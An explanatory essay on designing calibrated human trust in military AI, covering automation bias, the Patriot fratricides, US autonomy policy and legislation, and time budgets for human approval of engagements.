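# Designing human trust in military AI: supervised systems, autonomous systems and shared architectures

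## What trust in a military AI system means

Trust in a military AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when a mistake would be costly. These systems range from software that sorts surveillance images and suggests which ones a person should review, to air defences that can identify an incoming missile and fire on it. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the United States and other countries have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades, including the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the ideas about this kind of trust by studying older automation in cockpits, ships and factories.

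People who write about these systems usually put the human in one of three positions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it in time. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and carries out actions without any further human decision once someone has activated it. (The US Department of Defense has official categories of its own for weapons.)

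### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that dependence in given conditions, regardless of what people think of it. Reliance is what people do with the system's output, which may not match how they say they feel about it. A soldier can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and can also rely on a system without trusting it when orders or time pressure leave no better option.

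Researchers disagree about what sort of mental state trust is. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention and is closer to the definition given at the top. *Trust Us*, which compares the two definitions, suggests that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. This seems right for military use. An operator may think equally well of a targeting aid in combat and on exercise, but be willing to depend on it only on exercise, because a wrong answer there won't kill anyone.

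Lee and See also explain why operators' reliance on a system may not match their trust in it. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent operators from acting on their trust. They may have no time to switch on an automated function, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their ability to do the job by hand also affect reliance. An evaluator therefore cannot infer that a crew trusted a system from a log showing that the crew accepted nearly every recommendation, or predict from high trust ratings on a questionnaire what the crew will do with thirty seconds left.

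### Too much trust and too little

The aim in design is calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's actual performance. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal the two match. Above the diagonal trust exceeds capability, which is over-trust, and below it trust falls short, which they call distrust. Parasuraman and Riley had supplied the names for the behaviour that follows in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and it shows up as failures to monitor and as skewed decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. (There is no single agreed definition of "appropriate" trust in AI, as Mehrotra, Degachi, Vereschak and colleagues note in a review of the field, but most of the work on military systems can get by with this one.)

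The usual military example of over-trust is the Patriot missile system, which US forces trusted during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in conditions where it did not deserve that trust. In March and April of that year, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had identified both friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. The Army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which a battery can respond to in time only if it runs with a good deal of autonomy. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Defense Science Board task force observed in 2005 that operating this way required US forces to trust the automation.

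The causes of the Patriot shootdowns went beyond the crews. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, blamed "a complex mix of human and machine failures" when it introduced a study of Patriot by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. According to *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, the laboratory's assessment team traced the crews' apparent shortcomings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and unit commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) goes further back and treats the shootdowns as a case of flawed acquisition and software development. Some of these failures fit what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

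False alarms can lead a pilot to under-trust a fighter's missile-warning sensor. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 1998) reports a simulator study of how false alarms affect military pilots' trust in such a sensor. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the sensor makes 10,000 scans, a missile is present in 10 of them, and the sensor detects all 10. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other scans, it gives about 100 false alarms, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. After a month of this, a pilot may well start ignoring the sensor, even though it has never missed a missile. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as the common cause of disuse, and explain that designers often set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is.

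The pilot in this example is right to think that any single alarm is probably false. But it is a mistake to stop acting on alarms, because a needless evasive turn does little harm, while an unanswered missile may destroy the aircraft. How much trust is enough therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on how often the system is right.

Besides calibration on average, Lee and See say trust needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an image classifier is right 99 times in 100 over open desert and 70 times in 100 over a smoky town, an analyst who trusts it almost equally in both places has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. This can mean trusting the tracking function rather than the whole battery, or basing trust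 on how the system is performing today with a damaged sensor rather than on its record over the year. A crew that has learned to trust the Patriot in general has low specificity, and someone could be killed if the crew relies on a part that is failing, even if the system is usually reliable.

People who are more suspicious of automation are not always better at catching its failures. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, only as something to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's actual capability. Picking sceptical operators might therefore do nothing to prevent misuse.

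### Automation bias, and what monitoring does to people

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, or without looking for any. Over-trust is an attitude that can lead to this behaviour, but habit and workload can produce it too. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. They compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. According to CSET's summary of the report, organisations can employ the same technology differently, and their choices of doctrine, training and certification can build in the bias. If so, the bias depends partly on the unit, and a better display will not remove all of it.

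*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts automation bias with research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. Military decisions have high stakes and very often involve automation, so it is unclear in advance which tendency will be stronger.

To catch a machine's error, a person has to know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew on the bridge had the authority to intervene the whole time but did not, and the ship drifted further off course until it ran aground.

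Automation tends to erode the situation awareness of the people who supervise it. The classic account of how this happens is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with process plants and includes some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system and occasionally takes over when something goes wrong that the machine cannot handle. Taking over was always the hardest part of the job, and operators are now less prepared for it because the automation does the easier work that used to give them practice.

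Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. That operator has to take over just when something is wrong with the plant and running it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and half-made decisions, which were far more useful than raw readings. Someone who must act at once has to do without them.

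Human monitoring is not a reliable safeguard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a human can, the human cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

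The argument applies to an air defence crew with little change, although the crew has less time than most plant operators and an enemy may be trying to cause the fault. Trust is also harder to calibrate when a system rarely fails, because its operator sees few failures to learn from.

### Performance trust and moral trust

So far "capability" has meant a single quantity, which is adequate for many machines. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they came to distinguish several kinds of trust. They asked people to place 62 words connected with trustworthiness, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and trust that it will not put you at risk. They expected two clusters and found four, which they labelled reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance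 trust and the others moral trust. A later version of their questionnaire adds benevolence to moral trust.

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested the four-part version in 2019. They recruited 798 people online and kept 759 for analysis. Each participant read a short description of a robot at work, such as one choosing airport travellers for pat-downs, and rated it. They rated it again after reading that its behaviour had changed, for example that it now ignored the airport's procedures. Ratings of reliable and capable moved together, as did ratings of ethical and sincere, but the four did not separate cleanly. The results therefore support two broad kinds of trust and only partly support a finer division. The participants were also paid forty cents to read about imaginary robots, so their situation was quite different from that of a crew with a real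 weapon.

Distinguishing even two kinds of trust can change how systems compare. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes an AI system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby. It does very well on performance trust. Yet the law of war includes a principle of proportionality, which forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and this system has no means of respecting it. A second system might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A single trust score based on successful strikes would rank the first system higher. A score that averages everything may rank them equal, and a commander could not tell from it which system would fire into a crowded street. Wood considers the question "which is more trustworthy?" flawed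 because it combines qualities that can conflict.

The word "moral" adds nothing where somebody can write the whole task down and test it. If "destroy vehicles without excessive harm to civilians" could be specified that way, the first system would just be bad at its task, and performance trust would cover the matter. Malle and Ullman concede that when the question is "do you trust X to do Y?" and Y is properly specified, one question may be all that anyone needs. Their measure is for cases where Y cannot be specified, which are common in war. A machine also has no ethics to speak of. Wood allows that applying moral trust to one is awkward, and Malle and Ullman let respondents answer "Does Not Fit" for any item, partly because asking about the ethical integrity of a neural network may strike people as absurd. Moral trust in a weapon is probably trust in the people who decided what it must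 refuse to do.

### Who is doing the trusting

Operators, commanders, testers and the public are in different positions when they decide whether to trust a military AI system. The operator has to decide immediately whether to trust one output, and usually has direct experience of the system. The commander decides whether to send the system on a mission, often based on other people's reports, and depends on the crew as much as on the software. A tester's job is to withhold trust until there is evidence for it, then specify the conditions in which it is justified. The public never uses the system and has to trust the institutions that build, test and command it.

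People often trust at a distance like this. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the profession's education and regulation, without knowing anything about the particular engineer. ARI wants pre-contract certification to play a similar role for weapons. It would give the armed forces and Congress the same evidence about where a system deserves trust and where it is most likely to fail.

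People with the same evidence may disagree about whether a system is trustworthy and all be right. Wood imagines a highly lethal attack drone offered to two forces. A regular unit fighting a comparable enemy might find it highly trustworthy because it is capable and reliable at killing that enemy. Peacekeepers on a humanitarian mission might find it deeply untrustworthy because nothing it does well helps them.

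## Settling the human role and what trust then rests on

Designers have to decide early which judgments a person will make and when, because this determines who needs to trust the system and what they can base that trust on. A single strike involves several judgments, so saying that there is a human in the loop doesn't specify which ones the person makes. People have to decide whether force is justified, what kinds of thing the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. Then a person or the software has to decide whether a particular object is of a permitted kind, whether attacking it now would harm too many civilians, and whether to call off the attack because something has changed.

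Suppose a ship at anchor needs protection from small explosive boats. At dusk the captain could authorise the guns to fire at any unlit boat that approaches fast, and leave the rest to the software. Or the software could flag each such boat and wait for an officer to confirm it. Both arrangements use the same guns, radar and classifier. But in the first, the captain has to trust that the rule will be right for every boat that turns up that night, including a fishing boat speeding home. In the second, the officer decides about one boat at a time, using a radar track and a camera picture.

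The hardware does not determine the human role either. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call once the drone has found a potential target. A change of orders could remove that step overnight. The operators' good experience with the drone would then be weak evidence for trusting it, because they gained all of it while checking each target themselves.

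| | Human-supervised system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Who must trust it | Mainly the operator, who accepts or stops individual actions | Mainly the commander who sends it and the officials who approved it |
| When trust forms | In training, then continually during use | Before activation |
| On what evidence | The display, other sensors and experience of the system | Test results, earlier missions and the limits on where and how it operates |
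| What transparency is for | Helping the operator judge this action in time to change it | Helping testers and commanders predict behaviour beforehand, and investigators explain it afterwards |
| What delay does | Uses up the time for human judgment | Makes the last human judgment out of date |
| How failure first shows | Often as an odd recommendation or action that the operator may catch | Often as the damage itself, or as silence |

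Delay is easy to overlook in an autonomous system because it doesn't wait for human confirmation, but the time since the captain set the rule grows all night. Suppose a ferry breaks down nearby at two in the morning and its passengers leave in fast boats with no lights. Nobody has judged that situation, and the guns will act on a decision made hours earlier. An officer confirming each boat could judge it, but might have no time left to look at the picture once the radar and software have finished.

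Failure shows differently in supervised and autonomous systems because a supervisor has a chance to notice a mistake before anyone is hurt. The supervisor may still miss it, as happened in 2003, when Patriot batteries with crews killed three airmen.

### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on these roles is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which tasked the Pentagon with rewriting the directive. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The press seems not to have reported a new version by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest confirmed US policy,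 but it may no longer be current.

That text distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the military intends to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition at the end. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. (So an air defence battery in automatic mode is "autonomous" in the directive's vocabulary even with a crew at the console. For questions of trust it belongs with the supervised systems, as long as the crew really can stop it in time.)

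Some of these boundaries depend more on procedure and intention than on engineering. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the intended target is in view when the seeker switches on. A drone that could choose its own targets can also count as semi-autonomous if the military doesn't intend to use that ability.

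Systems in every category must be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define this phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the environment. The phrase does not require a human in the loop, although even officers have read it that way. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The 2023 update did not add such a requirement. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters that the directive does not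 prohibit any particular weapon system.

Britain uses a similar phrase. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean real-time supervision or control through parameters set beforehand, so the captain who writes a rule at dusk and the officer who confirms each boat could both satisfy it. The British wording is clearer than the American that a person need not be watching, but neither specifies when watching is necessary.

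The U.S. Department of Defense is more specific about interfaces. Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, for example by seeing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. These demands are sensible, but a display could arguably meet them without showing the operator the software's confidence level when it identifies a blip as a missile.

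The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. After later software changes, new tests must confirm that critical safety features still work. Before fielding, developers must have shown that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its environment, data or use. Under the directive's definitions, the goal is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not to minimise risk by never firing.

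The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon may need another review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against fast or massed attacks, provided they select equipment and not people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

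The exemption for supervised defences probably covers Patriot and Aegis. A decent argument for it is that these systems protect people from missiles and armed forces have used them for decades. But the exemption rests on the assumption that a supervisor reduces the need for senior scrutiny, which is doubtful when the supervisor may have only seconds to act. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also gives developers a reason to call their products semi-autonomous. Just Security warns that contractors will often use whatever terms win contracts.

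### Why decision-support software fits badly

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it lists pointing out potential targets and prioritising selected ones among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. It therefore covers target ranking by a drone's own software, but probably not by a program at headquarters that sends its ranking to the crew, although the crew may rely on that program just as heavily.

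Suppose (again, the numbers are invented) that such a program sorts through 4,000 buildings and gives an officer a list of 40, from which the officer picks 10 to strike. Formally, the officer has selected every target, whether after an hour with the list or ten seconds, so any missile that hits them is being used semi-autonomously. But the program excluded the other 3,960 buildings before the officer could consider them, and it may have listed a school because of an old photograph.

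The directive still covers the missile, so whoever launches it must use appropriate judgment and obey the law of war. But the directive's testing and interface requirements would apply to the missile and its launcher, not to the program in which the mistake began.

Newer software fits the Pentagon's categories even less well. Just Security discusses what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear which category this would fall into. If many platforms share information and each does part of the work, the autonomy may not be in any one weapon.

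The Pentagon has described its direction inconsistently. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true if AI initiates only actions such as redirecting a camera, but not if it also initiates strikes. The directive would not resolve this, because it has no category for a system that starts a chain of decisions that a person finishes.

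Other Pentagon guidance does cover this software, but it has less force. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Operators can't keep their trust in line with a system's performance if nobody measures that performance. The 10 projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

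### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. As Liang describes it, human operators would have to be able to supervise covered systems, with a way to intervene or end an action, a fail-safe route to manual control, and enough data to monitor the system. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would write the existing review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

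The supervision clause could mean either that a weapon must allow for supervision or that someone must supervise it throughout each mission. Under the first reading, a drone that flies out of radio range might comply. Under the second, it wouldn't, and the bill would rule out much of what the committee seems to endorse, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

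The near-miss repository could matter more for trust because it would let crews and commanders see failures from other units. The independent testing the bill relies on is less secure, since the administration's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational test office by two thirds.

The House version would require the Pentagon to update its policy and take many of the same issues into account, but it leaves more of the detail to the department. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final act when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If the Senate language is cut from the final act, it may well return, because it largely follows a bill by Senators Reed and Coons. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after the Democrats' victory in November's elections, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense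 Readout* (2026).

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Senate draft would authorise a similar command with authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could speed up useful trials, but it would also create a potential conflict of interest by giving some testing to an organisation whose purpose is to get these systems into use.

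### Where the judgment belongs

None of these texts settles when the decisive human judgment should take place. In a test case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area. Under the directive, a legitimate "specific target group" can be a particular formation but not a model of tank, and the directive doesn't cover a formation that has broken up.

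Ramos holds that judgment belongs at the moment force is used. For the tanks, this means a person has to look at the new scene before the drones attack. The advantage is that nobody needs to have predicted the scene. If one tank has stopped beside a clinic, or a crew has climbed out with their hands up, a person can see that and refuse.

This only works if the person has a link to the drones and time to look. If the enemy jams the link, the drones have to turn back, because attacking anyway would abandon the requirement that a person judge at the moment of force. Someone who takes this position can accept that and say a missed strike is better than a wrongful one. I think that is reasonable for an attack on tanks that will still be there tomorrow, but much less so for a ship with a missile coming at it, where holding fire may get the crew killed.

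A person can also be present without exercising judgment. Someone who has only been monitoring may lack the current picture that Bainbridge's operators needed, and that picture matters most in an unforeseen situation. The "moment" can be stretched, too. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal. A gap of a few seconds between choice and impact is probably harmless, but twenty minutes raises the tank problem again. Anyone who holds this position needs to specify the longest acceptable gap.

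Governments have been reluctant to require that a person verify an AI-selected target before a strike. In September 2026, US and Russian negotiators at the UN got such a requirement removed from a draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post.

An article from West Point on designing lethal decisions locates control chiefly in design, and there is much to support this view. By the time an operator sees a target, engineers have already decided what the sensors can distinguish, what confidence threshold the classifier must meet, and what the system does when it loses contact. The Army's assessment found that some of the Patriot crews' apparent failings stemmed from developers' decisions. Designers also have time to deliberate and can test their choices thousands of times, which nobody can do while a missile is in the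 air.

But designers know least about the particular battle. Unless they anticipated that the tanks might scatter, the drones will respond in a way nobody planned or tested. The directive's fallback of breaking off or asking for input may not help, because something must first detect that the engagement no longer matches what the commander intended. Scattered tanks still look like tanks and may still be inside the permitted area. Similarly, when a Patriot misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, nothing indicates to the system that anything is unusual. Rapid reprogramming can fix the problem only for the next mission, and only if somebody was monitoring this one.

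Control through design also depends on who can overrule the designers, because a supplier's limits protect people only while the customer accepts them or can't remove them. Liang reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

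The remaining position is that humans command machines through mission orders and encoded limits. Commanders already direct people they cannot see by telling them what to achieve and why, and by limiting how they may do it. For a machine, the commander would set the targets, area, duration and conditions for breaking off. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The commander likewise decides while there is time to deliberate, and takes responsibility for what the machine then does within those terms.

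This leaves the judgment to someone who knows the mission's purpose and something about the place, and it is the most practical of the three when no link will survive. But the comparison with human subordinates is weaker than it looks. If the brigade wanted the tanks destroyed to keep them from reaching a bridge by dawn, a lieutenant who saw them fleeing in the other direction would understand that the purpose had been met and might let them go. Unless tests have shown that the drones can reliably act on a purpose, they have only the limits and will attack whatever still fits the description. The medical comparison has the same gap, because a doctor and the family interpret the document when a patient falls ill in a way it doesn't cover.

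The commander can tighten the limits. If the drones may attack only within five minutes of the last sighting, and only while at least four tanks are together, the scattered formation is safe from them. But someone has to anticipate that the tanks might scatter in order to write that rule, and every added condition also prevents some strikes the commander would have wanted.

So only the first position lets a person judge an unforeseen situation as it arises, and only if there is a link, time and a prepared person. Without those, designers and commanders can at most choose in advance what the machine does when its instructions no longer fit, and the machine has to detect that they don't. The right default depends on the case. If drones turn back from scattered tanks, the mission is lost, but if a ship's guns stop firing because the boats look unfamiliar, the ship itself may be lost. A person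 should choose the default before anyone switches the system on, knowing which of the two errors they are accepting.

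## Calculating whether there is time for a human decision

A person can judge an unforeseen situation only if there is time to look at it. Designers can estimate that time by taking how long the chance to act lasts and subtracting the time needed for everything else that has to happen. The radio link and the crew cause some of the delay, so the software's specification won't show it.

### Machine, link and human latency

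Machine latency is the time the sensors and software take to turn a signal into an output. If recommendations regularly arrive after the operator has had to act, the operator will learn to ignore them, however accurate they are. Very fast output also has a drawback, because the operator sees the machine's answer before forming their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared people who saw an AI's advice at the start with people who saw it only after giving their own answer. Those who saw it at the start were quicker but over-relied on it more, with or without time pressure. A second or two of machine latency may therefore do no harm if the operator spends it looking at the radar track.

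Link latency is the time data and commands spend travelling between the machine and the person. It is common where units lack computing power on the spot and work from buffered data, according to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. The operator is then looking at the past. With a two-second delay, a missile flying at 300 metres per second is 600 metres closer than the screen shows. An operator who notices the error may blame the tracking software and go on distrusting it after the link recovers, while one who doesn't notice will trust the picture too much. (What the system should do if the link fails altogether is a matter for its architecture.)

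Human latency is the time a person takes to notice the output, understand it, decide and act. Trust can shorten or lengthen it. People who distrust a recommendation spend time checking it, but people who trust the automation highly may react slowly when they have to step in, because they weren't ready to. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the field, describes the evidence on trust and response time as mixed, so a designer shouldn't assume that a more trusting crew will respond faster.

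### The time budget

The time budget is what remains for judgment after every other delay:

*time for judgment = time available − (sensing + processing + transmission + display + response)*

Response here means everything that follows the decision, including an interceptor's flight to its target. In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second it arrives in 28.

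| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until arrival | 83 s | 28 s |
| Sensing (confirming that the track is real) | 6 s | 6 s |
| Processing (classifying it) | 2 s | 2 s |
| Transmission | 2 s | 2 s |
| Display (raising the alert and getting the officer's attention) | 5 s | 5 s |
| Response (giving the order, launching, reaching the missile) | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for judgment | 53 s | None (2 s short) |

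The officer has most of a minute to decide whether to fire at the slower missile. The ship cannot stop the faster one in time even if the officer approves instantly, and neither training nor a better screen will change that. If the designers require approval anyway, the crew will either lose the ship or learn to press the button without reading. The realistic options are to let the system fire by itself within limits set beforehand, or to accept that the system cannot defend against this missile.

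A time budget based on average delays can look safer than it is. A missile travelling at 600 metres per second arrives in 42 seconds, which leaves the officer 12 seconds for judgment. But if one message in twenty takes 12 seconds to get through instead of two, the officer will sometimes have only two seconds. The budget should use the delays that occur in bad conditions, especially since an enemy may be jamming the link. It should also allow for several missiles at once. If one officer has to handle four of the slower missiles arriving together, the 53 seconds become 13 for each.

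Designers also need to know how long the judgment takes when nobody is hurrying. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the average person took five to six seconds to compare two photographs of strangers' faces. So 12 seconds might be enough to check a camera picture of an approaching object. It probably isn't enough to call another ship and ask whether it has a helicopter in the area, which may be the check that matters. Testers can find out by timing crews on realistic cases without a limit, then comparing how long the crews who got it right took with the time available.

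### When the queue sets the limit

The time available to decide on an incoming missile depends on its speed and distance. For a list of buildings or vehicles, it often depends on how many recommendations the software produces and how many the commander wants reviewed by evening. If 20 reviewers each work eight hours, they have 576,000 seconds in total, which allows nearly ten minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations or about 58 seconds for each of 10,000.

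A staff of twenty is realistic. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about that many people with the Maven Smart System, software that helps find and identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that they performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with over two thousand support staff. This saves a great deal of labour, but if the software both replaces those people and produces more recommendations, each remaining person has more to approve and less time for each recommendation.

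Even 58 seconds overstates the time available for each decision. If opening a file and loading its images takes 30 seconds, 28 remain for thinking. Recommendations also don't arrive evenly through a shift. If half of the 10,000 come in during one hour, perhaps because a battle has started, the reviewers have 14 seconds for each, including the loading time. They can't use the spare time they had during a quiet morning. They can let a backlog build up, but some of the vehicles will have moved by the time they reach the end of it.

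Accounts differ on whether this happened with Lavender, the software Israel used in Gaza to recommend people to target. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief relies on reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and could not meaningfully verify the lists. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports that operators had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, raising the required confidence level would have changed more than giving reviewers more time.

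### What time pressure does to judgment

In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a Stanford Daily opinion piece, Gupta (2026) warned that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a Wharton School preprint. Gupta reported this one statistic accurately, but readers could easily take it to mean that hurried people followed bad advice three times as often, which they did not.

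In the experiment with the time limit, 485 people answered seven logic puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. About half of them had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no limit. They could consult a chatbot on all but one puzzle. The researchers had set it up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those without a time limit followed it 74.6% of the time, and those with 30 seconds followed it 72.3% of the time.

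The tripling appears when Shaw and Nave pool this experiment with two others and compare following bad advice with overriding it and solving the puzzle correctly. Time pressure cut these successful overrides by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2% of the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. Failed overrides, in which people rejected the advice but still gave a wrong answer, rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. By these figures, roughly four people followed the bad advice for each person who successfully overrode it when there was no time limit, and roughly thirteen when there was. So the odds tripled mainly because successful overrides became rare. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from 1.03, which would mean almost no effect, to 9.88.

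The limit did harm people's reasoning. On the puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, 46.9% of the unhurried group answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of the hurried group. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the gap. The tripling may not carry over to yes-or-no approval at all, because an officer who suspects that a recommendation to fire is wrong can simply refuse, while someone who suspects that a chatbot is wrong about a puzzle still has to work out the right answer and may need more than 30 seconds to do it.

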